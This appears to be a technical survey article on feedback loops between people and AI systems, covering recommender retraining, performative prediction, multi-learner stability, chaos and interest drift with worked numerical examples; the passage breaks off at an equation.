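# Feedback loops between people and AI systems: how they become unstable or misaligned

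## Feedback, stability and alignment in systems of people and AI

A feedback loop is a chain of influence in which an agent's output changes the input it later receives. People and AI systems increasingly act on each other's output, which creates such loops. In a social media feed, for example, a program called a recommender ranks posts, putting those it predicts a person will click at the top. The platform logs which posts she clicks and which she scrolls past, and periodically retrains the recommender on the log. The retrained recommender ranks posts differently, which changes what she sees and therefore what she clicks. Over months, the new rankings may also change what she likes, which would change her clicks too.

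A feedback loop is unstable if it fails to settle, as when a viewer's watch time keeps swinging up and down or climbs until she has no hours left. A loop is misaligned if it settles in a state that she, on reflection, would not want. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, offers good tools against instability. But it takes the desired setting as given, and with people, much of the problem is working out what that setting should be.

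### The vocabulary of feedback

The state of a system is what one must know about it now to predict what it will do next. For the feed, this includes the recommender's stored estimates of the person's interests. It also includes her actual interests, habits and patience, which the platform cannot observe directly. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe the AI and its users in the same way. Each has an internal state, a rule for how inputs update that state, and a rule for how the state produces outputs. Each side's outputs are the other's inputs.

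A small example models boredom. A viewer's watch time is the quality of the video multiplied by her attention span. Her attention span in the next round is half her current one plus the quality of the video she has just watched. If the quality is always 1, an attention span of 2 stays at 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. A state that the system reproduces exactly is called a fixed point. If her attention span starts at 3 instead, it falls to 2.5, 2.25 and then 2.125, moving back towards 2. A fixed point is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The recommender receives only the watch time, and a low figure may result from a poor video or a bored viewer.

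Gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation. Suppose a friend borrows a person's phone and clicks on ten cycling videos. The recommender retrains and shows more cycling, and the next week the phone's owner clicks on five more cycling videos than she otherwise would have. The gain is 0.5, and the disturbance dies away. Feedback that shrinks a deviation is damping. If the ten clicks had led to twelve extra ones, the gain would be 1.2 and the feedback would be reinforcing. Cycling would then take up more and more of the feed, though nobody had chosen it, until something else, such as the supply of cycling videos, limited the growth.

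Engineers call reinforcing feedback positive and damping feedback negative, but other people use the words to mean good and bad, which causes confusion. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, cite a survey that uses "negative" for a reinforcing loop, in which prison cuts people off from finance and so increases reoffending. They also warn that the label doesn't determine whether a system is stable. Reinforcing feedback need not grow without limit, since something else in the system can constrain it, and negative feedback can fail to settle a system if it pushes against the deviation too strongly or too late.

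Delay is the time a change takes to get around the loop, here from a click to the ranking that reflects it. Suppose a person watches half an hour a day too much, and each day a rule cuts their viewing by exactly the excess it has measured. The excess is gone by the next day if the measurement is current. If the measurement is one day old, the excess in hours runs 0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5, 0 and repeats forever.

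### Parties and channels

These loops involve more than users and recommenders. Content creators make what the ranking rewards, and may leave if it rewards them too little. Chatbots converse with users. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, may also read, post and buy. Influence passes among all these parties through four channels, at very different speeds.

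In a feed, the feedback loop runs through retraining on logged behaviour. The log holds reactions only to what the system showed, much as a lender, in an example from Pagan and colleagues, learns about repayment only from the people whose loans it approved. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the outcome as a rich-get-richer process, in which small initial differences grow with each round.

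A conversation can form a feedback loop without retraining the model. A chatbot computes each reply from the text of the exchange so far, including its own earlier replies and the user's reactions to them, so the loop closes within minutes. The chatbot's influence on the user can reach well beyond the topic. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) lists effects on what people attend to, when they check the output and how they delegate. The paper proposes training assistants on the results of whole workflows, but raises the objection that such an assistant might shape users' beliefs, trust or reliance in ways they never explicitly endorsed.

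Visible popularity counts create a feedback loop even if no machine learns anything. A reader sees the number of likes under a post and adds her own, so the next reader sees a higher number. An AI agent that reads the page sees the same number. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences on platforms spread less through direct persuasion than through patterned exposure, because ranking and visibility follow such social signals.

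The slowest channel is the reuse of AI output as training data. People publish text that language models wrote or edited, developers train new models on web pages that include it, and the output of those models goes back on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, including text that AI only edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year over the previous two years. These figures describe crawlable pages, and developers may filter out much of the AI-generated text before training. In the equations of *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), heavy dependence on AI moves the coupled system into a degraded equilibrium. The model's output there is closer to human writing but further from the world that both describe, so agreement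 between people and the model is poor evidence that either is right.

### Coevolution and the use of a tool

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines coevolution as "a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other". For example, a recommender that retrains on its users' behavior will have changed after a month of use, and its users may have changed too. Researchers therefore can't treat it as fixed, as they could a hammer, which may influence what its user notices but doesn't change because of how she swings it.

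Feedback between people and those who serve them is not new. Broadcasters have long read their ratings, and a good librarian remembered what a reader enjoyed. Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that technology and society have always shaped each other, but argue that recommenders do this to a much greater degree. Recommenders are pervasive on online platforms, and personal data makes them persuasive. They record each suggestion and the choice that followed, and they retrain quickly with little human oversight. The number of interactions between users and products also makes the whole system hard to predict.

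The results can surprise people who look at one user at a time. In 2017, navigation services sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Each route made sense for the driver who received it, but drivers who followed the routes changed the travel times used to choose later ones. In online retail, "people who bought this also bought" recommendations may widen the range of things each customer buys while concentrating overall purchases on popular products.

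It is easier to show that the full loop can run this way than to establish how often it does. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the available data typically record what users chose but not the recommendations they saw first, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their recommenders. Much of the argument about these systems therefore rests on models, and a very small one is useful for following it.

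### Where a loop rests and whether it gets there

Let x(t) be the hours that a person spends on some kind of content, say short videos, on day t. On reflection she wants to spend 1 hour. Suppose that the whole loop, recommender and person together, obeys the rule

x(t+1) = c + g(x(t) − c).

Subtracting c from both sides shows that each day multiplies the deviation from c by g, so after t days the deviation is g^t times its starting value. The number c is the fixed point and g is the gain. If g is between −1 and 1, the deviation dies out, and if g is below −1 or above 1, it grows. The 1 hour she wants is not in the equation, so the system can be stable but misaligned, settling at a value of c other than 1 hour. Starting from 1.5 hours, four choices of c and g give the following results.

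| Fixed point c | Gain g | Hours on successive days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, 1.0625 | settles where she wants to be |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375 | settles at twice what she wants |
| 1 | −1.2 | 1.5, 0.4, 1.72, 0.136 | growing swings around what she wants |
| 2 | −1.2 | 1.5, 2.6, 1.28, 2.864 | growing swings around twice what she wants |

A negative gain means that the response overshoots. After a day with too many short videos, the recommender shows her fewer and she is tired of them, so she watches too little the next day. With g = −1.2, the shortfall is larger than the first day's excess. With c = 1, the right fixed point exists, and she would stay at exactly 1 hour if she began there, but any disturbance grows. Within a week, the equation gives her a negative number of hours. With a floor at zero, the swings stop growing but continue, and she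 alternates between 0 and 2.2 hours. Her average is then 1.1 hours, which would look good in a monthly report even though she isn't happy with any of the days.

With c = 2 and g = 0.5, the loop is stable, so a check for instability alone would find no fault. But suppose she decides to cut down and one day manages exactly 1 hour. Over the next three days her use rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 hours, because the loop damps her resolution like any other disturbance. Lowering the gain to 0.1 would only return her to 2 hours sooner (1.9 by the next day), so she needs a lower c to cut down lastingly.

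In real systems, a change in what the recommender optimises may well change both c and g, and when several systems retrain at once, a table of such factors replaces g. Stability and alignment are still separate properties in richer models. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one of them keener on a certain item than the other. Users left if the platform did not recommend the item to them, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps the less keen group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed at that size. That loop is stable by the ordinary test, even though the platform lost most of the less keen group. In another of their simulations, which was also stable, the recommender began by underestimating one group's interest, and new clicks corrected the estimate until the error was gone. The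 simulations rest on convenient assumptions about how people leave, join and click, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction for public trust in AI. A society may return to low trust after every shock, so the low trust is stable, but this stability does not make the arrangement legitimate. High trust can be close to the point where the system becomes unstable.

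### A standard that the loop can move

The example assumed that the feed could not change the 1 hour she wants. Suppose instead that her actual use stays at 2 hours, and that each day the amount she wants moves a tenth of the remaining way towards it. After thirty days she wants 1.96 hours. The misalignment has almost vanished, although the feed has not improved. The loop led her astray by the standard she held at the start of the month, but by the end it gives her almost exactly what she wants.

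Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. Großmann also notes that "misaligned" has two uses. Some writers use it for a system that departs from a target specified in advance, and others for a system whose results turned out badly. Großmann favours targets fixed in advance because people can describe almost any harm as unintended in hindsight. This is sensible, but a fixed target does not allow for people changing their minds for good reasons. For example, someone whom a recommender leads to jazz, and who is still glad of it ten years later, has not obviously been harmed.

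Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined, but the drift does not justify so strong a conclusion. A claim of misalignment can still be tested if it specifies whose judgement it uses and from what date, although people may dispute which date to choose.

Kanwal and Tran would give up the fixed target. They describe preferences as having layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. Two hours of short videos may satisfy a person's want but violate a commitment, so "what the person wants" can have two answers even before any drift begins. Kanwal and Tran treat these layers as part of the system's state and ask whether the layers change over time in a way that is coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. One worry is that this licenses AI developers to steer what people want, which many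 already feared recommenders would do. They reply that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose, and that any system that structures interaction shapes them anyway. The second point is stronger because it establishes that no such system can be neutral, but it doesn't establish who should steer people's preferences.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses coupled equations to describe a user's values, an AI model and their environment, and looks for the threshold at which the AI's influence overpowers the person's own learning. Such a system can settle into a state where the user's values and the AI model fully agree, but the agreement alone doesn't show which of them changed.

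Asking people what they prefer does not avoid the feedback loop either. People favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results in terms of survival than when the doctor presents the same odds in terms of mortality. Kanwal and Tran take such findings to mean that a question helps to form the preference it elicits, which would also apply when a feed asks its users whether they would like to see less of something.

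## Stability when models retrain on people who react

So far we have assumed a value for the gain of a loop. In a real system, the gain depends on how strongly people react to a model and how much retraining changes the model in response. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows how the two combine when a learner, meaning whoever trains and deploys the model, retrains on data that its own predictions have changed. The paper calls such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant defaults, that becomes part of the data for the bank's next model.

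### Retraining as a loop

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once the learner has deployed θ. The rule that assigns a distribution to each model is the distribution map. The learner usually doesn't know this map. It collects data under the current model and fits the next one as if the data would stay the same:

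θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t)).

The loss measures how badly a model does on a data point. A model is performatively stable if retraining on data from people who have reacted to it returns the same model.

Suppose a video platform chooses θ, the hours of short videos that it offers a viewer each day. Her appetite on a given day is z hours, and the platform's loss is θ²/2 − zθ. For a fixed average appetite, the loss is lowest when θ equals that average. Left to herself, she would want 1 hour on average, but exposure raises her appetite, so that under θ her average is 1 + 0.25θ. Each retraining therefore sets

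θ(t+1) = 1 + 0.25θ(t).

Starting from 0, the platform offers 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and 1.328 hours, and settles at 1.33. The gain is 0.25.

In general, the gain depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point, or θ, changes by one unit. The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature, meaning that for every data point the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges from any starting model to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

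The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one parameter, θ. At the best fit, the average slope of the loss is zero. If the deployed model changes by h, the data move by at most εh, so the average slope at the old best fit changes by at most βεh. To reach the new best fit, the learner must shift θ until the slope is zero again. The slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, so the next model changes by at most (εβ/γ)h. If εβ/γ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result on maps that shrink distances, guarantees exactly one resting point. For the video platform, the slope of the loss is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1 and the bound equals the actual gain of 0.25.

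Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of these conditions is not met. If each hour offered raised the viewer's appetite by a full hour, the rule would be θ(t+1) = 1 + θ(t), and the platform would add an hour every round. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail even when people hardly react. Suppose the loss is yθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is only 0.01 times the current θ. If the current θ is slightly positive, so is y, and the next model minimizes the loss by setting θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the model after that sets θ to 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. A stable point exists at 0, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

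The condition is also stricter than necessary. In a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records, Perdomo and colleagues let loan applicants adjust three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines, to look safer to the lender. The adjustments followed a formula and did not change who defaulted. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little, but did not converge when they adjusted a lot. Only the smallest sensitivity tested, 0.01, satisfied the theorem's condition, but retraining also converged at other small values.

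### What a stable model leaves out

A learner that knew the distribution map could do better than retrain. It could choose the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the model itself produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal. For the video platform, replacing z with the average appetite 1 + 0.25θ gives

θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ,

which is lowest at θ = 2. The platform's loss there is −1, compared with −0.89 at the stable point. Retraining doesn't find the optimum, because each round takes the viewer's appetite as given. A platform that began at 2 hours would observe an average appetite of 1.5, cut its offer to 1.5, and drift back to 1.33.

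"Optimal" refers to the platform's loss, not the viewer's interests. If on reflection she wants 1 hour, retraining offers her a third more than that, and the platform's optimum offers her twice as much as she wants. Here a learner that ignores its own influence does less harm than one that accounts for it. The gap between the two outcomes widens as her appetite becomes easier to change.

| Extra appetite per hour offered | Where retraining settles | Platform's optimum |
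|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | as many hours as it can offer |
| 1.2 | does not settle | as many hours as it can offer |

The gap also depends on the loss. If the platform's loss were (θ − z)²/2, its only aim would be to match her appetite. It would retrain in the same way and settle at the same 1.33 hours, but this would now also be its optimum, provided that her day-to-day variation stayed the same. The two losses differ by z²/2, which does not affect the best fit to a fixed set of data but changes the optimum once the platform can influence z. So an outsider who watched the platform retrain could not tell whether it would gain from changing her appetite.

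A model trained only for accuracy may still gain by influencing the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so raising the predicted probability of heads makes heads more likely. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 77%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. The optimal model predicts 90%, and heads comes up 80% of the time. The optimal model is overconfident, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 compared with 0.179) because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable.

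When people react weakly, stable models are close to optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. In general, a stable model need not be close to an optimal one. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to constructed cases in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model.

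### Several learners, one population

When a viewer uses two video platforms, each one shapes the tastes she brings to the other. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) extends the convergence condition to any number of learners that share a population. Learner i deploys a model w_i, and the data depend on all the deployed models. The learner's best response is the model with the lowest average loss on those data. In each round, every learner replaces its model with its best response to the previous round's models.

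The derivation follows the one-learner argument. Let μ_i be the minimum curvature of learner i's average loss. Let a_ij be the most that a unit change in learner j's model can change the slope of that loss. If each learner j changes its model by h_j, the slope at learner i's old best response moves by at most a_i1 h_1 + a_i2 h_2 + … + a_ik h_k. Learner i must then shift its model to bring the slope back to zero, and because the curvature is at least μ_i, the shift is at most that sum divided by μ_i. So

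change in learner i's best response ≤ Γ_i1 h_1 + Γ_i2 h_2 + … + Γ_ik h_k, where Γ_ij = a_ij/μ_i.

Mahrous and Di Pietro call the table of numbers Γ the reflexivity matrix. Each row lists how strongly each learner's deployment can move one particular learner's best response. The diagonal entries are each learner's effect on itself.

Each round multiplies the list of deviations by at most Γ, so every deviation dies out if the powers of Γ shrink to zero. This happens when the spectral radius of Γ, its largest eigenvalue in absolute size, is below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches some pattern of deviations. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove the result by measuring each learner's deviation in its own units, chosen so that the largest deviation shrinks every round. By Banach's theorem, there is then a single stable set of models, which retraining approaches geometrically from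 any start. With one learner, Γ is a single number and the condition reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose that each of two platforms has an effect of 0.5 on itself and 0.6 on the other. The viewer's average appetite on each is then 1 plus 0.5 times the hours that platform offers plus 0.6 times the hours the other offers. Either platform alone would have a gain of 0.5 and settle at 2 hours. Together they have the matrix

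Γ = [0.5 0.6; 0.6 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. If both platforms offer 0.1 hours too much, both will offer 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 too much in the next round. If one offers 0.1 too much and the other 0.1 too little, the errors nearly cancel and shrink to 0.01. The eigenvalues are 1.1 and −0.1, so the spectral radius is 1.1. Starting from 2 hours each, the platforms go to 3.2, 4.52 and 5.97 hours. Engineers who tested either platform's own loop would measure a gain of 0.5 and find nothing wrong.

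Lowering the cross effect to 0.3 reduces the radius to 0.8, which makes the pair stable again. But it settles at 5 hours a day on each platform, 10 in total, for a viewer who would have wanted 1 hour on each without the platforms' influence.

The matrix also accounts for who influences whom. In a ring of 100 learners, where each affects only the next one with strength 0.5, a disturbance halves at each step and the spectral radius is 0.5. An earlier condition from Narang and colleagues combines all the influences into a single number, the square root of the sum of their squares. For the ring this number is 5, far above the limit of 1, even though the ring is stable.

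Large temporary swings can still occur when the radius is below 1. Suppose that two platforms each affect themselves with strength 0.5, and that the second affects the first with strength 5 but the first doesn't affect the second. The radius is 0.5, but an error of 0.1 on the second platform causes errors of 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25 on the first over the next four rounds. Mahrous and Di Pietro found the same pattern of growth before decay in simulations with 100 learners.

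A radius above 1 does not prove that a system is unstable either, because Γ contains only the sizes of effects and not their directions. In the example of the platforms with effects of 0.5 and 0.6, if hours on the first lowered the appetite for the second instead of raising it, Γ and its radius of 1.1 would stay the same. But the deviations would spiral inwards, shrinking by about a fifth each round.

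Estimating the matrix for real platforms would be hard because each entry describes how one learner's data would have differed if another had deployed something else, and outside events, such as a school holiday, may change both at once. Mahrous and Di Pietro treat this as a causal inference problem and leave open whether estimated radii would predict instability.

### What holds above the threshold

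The two platforms' rule is linear, which makes the bound exact, so they run away. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove a much narrower result for radii above 1 in general. For any radius 1 + s, with s between 0 and 1, they construct systems in which every learning rule does badly for a while.

In these systems, a hidden sign sets the direction of a small shift in the data. The stable points for the two signs lie far apart, and the distance between them grows as s shrinks. Each learner is given everything about the system except the sign, but it observes only its own noisy data and its own past models. The noise is so large that the learners can't reliably infer the sign in the early rounds, and models on the wrong side add at least a fixed amount of excess loss per round. The expected excess loss, averaged over the two signs, therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, up to a horizon of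 order 1/s.

The constant in the proof is 1/2, so failure is guaranteed for 5 rounds when the radius is 1.1 and for 50 rounds when it is 1.01. The theorem doesn't cover later rounds, by which time the learners may have worked out the sign. The construction also depends on noise, whereas the convergence theorem below the threshold assumes that learners observe the population exactly. Pooling information would not help in these systems, because the proof also covers a single learner that sees every signal. Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge that some systems above the threshold may still be learnable. Their result rules out a guarantee that covers every system with a radius above 1, which is a weaker claim than the "phase transition" in the paper's subtitle might suggest.

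### Overshoot and chaos

Moving only part of the way to the new best fit at each retraining can stabilize an unstable loop if the gain is negative, meaning that the system overshoots. If the gain is positive, a partial step only slows the growth of deviations. A half step multiplies a deviation by the average of 1 and the gain. With a gain of −1.2, that average is −0.1, and the swings vanish almost at once. With a gain of 1.1, it is 1.05, so the system still runs away, but more slowly.

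Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study a case of overshoot. Several learners predict the same outcome, as when hedge funds forecast a price and trade on their forecasts. Each learner's model gives the features of the data nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The outcome moves against each learner's model in proportion to that learner's influence, which for a fund could be its capital. In every round, each learner lowers the weights that added most to its error, raises the others, and rescales them all to sum to 1. A learning rate determines how far the weights move.

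This model has a stable point, which gives the lowest total loss across all the learners and is unique under a mild condition on the features. For any given amount of influence, the learners reach this point if their learning rates are small enough, even if they start from different models and learn at different rates. But for any fixed learning rate, the learners can behave chaotically if the sum of their influences is large enough. This can happen with only two features, and even with a single learner if it has enough influence.

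In a simplified version, the learners are identical and there are two equally useful, uncorrelated features of unit size. Near the stable point, each round multiplies a deviation by 1 − η(1 + L), where η is the learning rate and L is the learners' collective influence. With η = 0.1 and ten learners of influence 1, the factor is −0.1 and the learners settle quickly. With 25 learners it is −1.6, and they overshoot by more each round. Halving the learning rate brings the factor back to −0.3. To keep the system stable, each learner would have to lower its learning rate as others joined, even though its own influence had not changed.

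Piliouras and Yu prove a kind of chaos named after the mathematicians Li and Yorke. Two starting points form a Li–Yorke pair if the paths from them come arbitrarily close together infinitely often, but also move at least some fixed distance apart infinitely often. A system is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points, one too large to list even with an infinite list, in which every two points form such a pair. Two markets that look identical to a forecaster today may later look quite different, then nearly identical again, and continue this way forever.

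An uncountable set can be a negligible share of all starting points, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a typical market would behave this way. Piliouras and Yu add simulations that show chaotic behaviour, including when learners have only noisy estimates of how to improve.

In Piliouras and Yu's model, the learners fail to reach a resting point that is as good as possible for all of them by their own measure. More cautious learning would be enough to reach it. The two platforms that settled at 5 hours each had the opposite problem, since their loop worked smoothly but led to a bad resting point.

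### People who remember

The distribution map assumes that people react at once and that their past makes no difference, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. Real people react more slowly. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who may need months to build up a credit history after a lender changes its criteria.

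In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the population's next distribution depend on both its current distribution and the deployed model. The system is at rest when the distribution no longer changes under the model and the model is the best fit to that distribution. They prove that retraining converges to such a state if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the next distribution depends weakly enough on both the current one and the model.

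The population's memory can make that requirement stricter because, much like a second platform, it adds another route by which a deviation returns. In one of their examples, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome and θ the model, and the loss is squared error. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εd and the gain is 2ε. Without the memory term εd, retraining would converge for any ε below 1. With it, ε must be below 1/2. If ε is 0.6, neither the model's influence nor the population's memory would make the system unstable alone, but together they give a gain of 1.2.

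Other kinds of memory slow a loop down without making it unstable. Brown and colleagues also consider a population in which each round replaces only a fraction of the current distribution with the response to the latest model. Suppose that the fraction is a fifth and that the video viewer's gain without memory is 0.25. The gain becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The loop still settles, but cutting a deviation to a tenth takes 15 rounds instead of 2. If the gain without memory is −1.2 and the fraction is a half, the new gain is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so slow reactions stabilise a loop that would otherwise overshoot by more each round. Whether memory helps or harms therefore depends on how people's past affects their present behaviour, so for recommenders we need a model of how interests change.

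People also differ in how soon they learn about a change. Brown and colleagues model several groups, where one responds to the newest model, another to the one before it, and so on. A bank could retrain every round or keep each model until the slowest group has caught up. Both approaches converge in a similar number of rounds, but waiting means the bank retrains less often.

Memory also complicates the meaning of "optimal". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that Brown and colleagues define the optimum by the long-term loss from deploying one model forever. A learner that could change models over time might achieve a lower loss by first deploying a model that shifts the population, then switching to one that performs well on the shifted population.

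### Strong reactions and sudden ones

Many ordinary models fail the convergence condition even when people react weakly. Squared error in linear regression is not strongly convex for every data point unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters at all. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is realistic for loan applicants, who react to their credit scores and not to the network's parameters. The assumption also helps mathematically, because squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the parameters.

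Sudden reactions are a harder problem. Farina and Perdomo describe public schools in Wisconsin, where a student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff may receive extra help. A tiny change in the prediction can cause a jump in the student's actual chances, so no finite sensitivity ε describes the reaction. In an extreme version, based on an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a school predicts each year's dropout risk as a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is at least 1/2, the school intervenes and nobody drops out. Otherwise, everybody drops out. Retraining on the latest year's data makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. No single prediction is stable, because each one leads to an outcome that contradicts it.

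Even where a stable model exists, finding it may take impractically long in the worst case. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is just above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and include finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the population responds linearly.

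This is because the way a population reacts can encode a difficult problem. Take any continuous map T from models to models. Suppose that when the learner deploys x, the data have mean (1 − λ)x + λT(x), for some small λ > 0. With the many-parameter version of the video platform's loss, retraining replaces x with this mean. A model is then stable only if T(x) = x, so any method that reliably found stable models would also find fixed points of T. Because most of the mean is x, εβ/γ can be very close to 1. The closer it is to 1, though, the more precisely one must locate the stable model for the problem to be hard.

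Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that some populations require a number of retraining rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, no matter how the learner chooses which models to try. These populations are worst cases. A stable point is easy to find with one parameter, as in the video example, and the proof gives no reason to think that real viewers resemble the constructed populations. Still, a better retraining method can't extend the guarantee far past the threshold for every population unless problems in PPAD are easier than most computer scientists believe.

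Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the learner choose at random among several models. Their result applies to learning rules with no regret. A learner's regret is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. A rule has no regret if the average regret per round tends to zero whatever data arrive. Common methods such as gradient descent with shrinking steps have this property under suitable conditions. Suppose a learner follows such a rule for T rounds and then picks one of its T models at random for each new prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that, in expectation, no single model would beat this mixture by more than the average regret on the data the mixture produces.

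The proof splits the mixture's disadvantage against any rival model into two parts. One is the difference between expected and observed losses, which averages out to zero. The other is the average regret, which the learning rule keeps small. Neither part depends on how people respond, so the theorem needs no limit on how strongly or suddenly they react, though it does assume bounded losses. Over T rounds, the remaining disadvantage falls in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. For strongly convex losses, it falls faster, at roughly 1/T. Farina and Perdomo extend the argument to any number of learners and to populations with memory.

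One such rule for the school is to retrain on all past years instead of only the latest. After a first year with no dropouts, its predictions are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, and they approach 1/2, which is also the optimal prediction. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that using the history of past distributions also speeds up convergence in some other settings.

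But the school still intervenes whenever its prediction reaches 1/2, which happens every other year. So although the prediction has settled, one year's students get help and the next year's do not. This is a much weaker kind of stability than returning to a fixed point after a disturbance. It is also compatible with the chaos Piliouras and Yu describe, because the guarantee for gradient descent relies on steps that shrink over time, and their learners keep a fixed learning rate.

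Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem helps to explain why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. However, the bounds they assume are partly what prevents such loops, as the two platforms with effects of 0.5 and 0.6 illustrate. Suppose each platform can offer at most 8 hours a day. Retraining takes them from 2 hours each to 3.2, 4.52, 5.97, 7.57 and then 8, where they stay. The viewer's average appetite for each platform is now 9.8 hours, so neither platform could lower its loss by offering less, and the pair is performatively stable at a combined 16 hours a day.

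## How repeated recommendation moves interests and opinions

The viewer in the last section had a single appetite, which depended only on what the platforms offered at the time. Real people have many interests and opinions, and these can build up over months of recommendations. Whether they settle depends on how each exposure changes them. Platforms can't observe this effect directly, so most researchers start by assuming a rule for how it works.

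### When an interest drifts without limit

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates two effects that people often confuse. In the paper's terms, an "echo chamber" occurs when a person's interest in an item or category grows or shrinks because she keeps seeing it, and a "filter bubble" occurs when the recommender serves only a limited selection. Either can occur alone. Someone with unchanging tastes can have a narrow feed, and someone who plays the same ten records at home, without a recommender, may love them more each year.

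Let μ be a person's interest in an item, positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it. To study the echo chamber alone, suppose she sees the same item over and over. Her interest is weakly degenerate if, for any given distance, μ eventually moves further than that from its starting value, even if it later comes back. It is strongly degenerate if, for any given distance, μ eventually stays beyond that distance.

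The first theorem of Jiang and colleagues shows that weak degeneracy occurs if there is some level of interest at or above which the next exposure always has a chance of raising interest, and at or below which it always has a chance of lowering it. (The theorem also requires a technical continuity assumption.) This condition is enough because, from anywhere inside a given range of interest, however wide, a long enough run of steps in one direction leads out, and the probability of such a run never falls below some fixed positive number. With endless exposures, the person's interest is therefore certain to leave the range eventually.

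A user's interest can be weakly degenerate without a feedback loop. Suppose each exposure raises or lowers her interest by 0.01 on the toss of a coin. Her interest is weakly degenerate because it will eventually pass any level, but it will also return to its starting value infinitely often. So weak degeneracy alone is poor evidence of a runaway loop.

The second theorem proves strong degeneracy under two more conditions. Each step in the user's interest must be smaller than some fixed size. The average step must also be upward by at least some fixed amount once interest is high enough, and downward by at least that amount once it is low enough. Far from zero, this steady push outweighs the random ups and downs. Each time interest leaves a wide range, it has a better than even chance of never returning, so it eventually leaves for good.

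Without randomness, the simplest rule is linear:

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)μ(t) + b.

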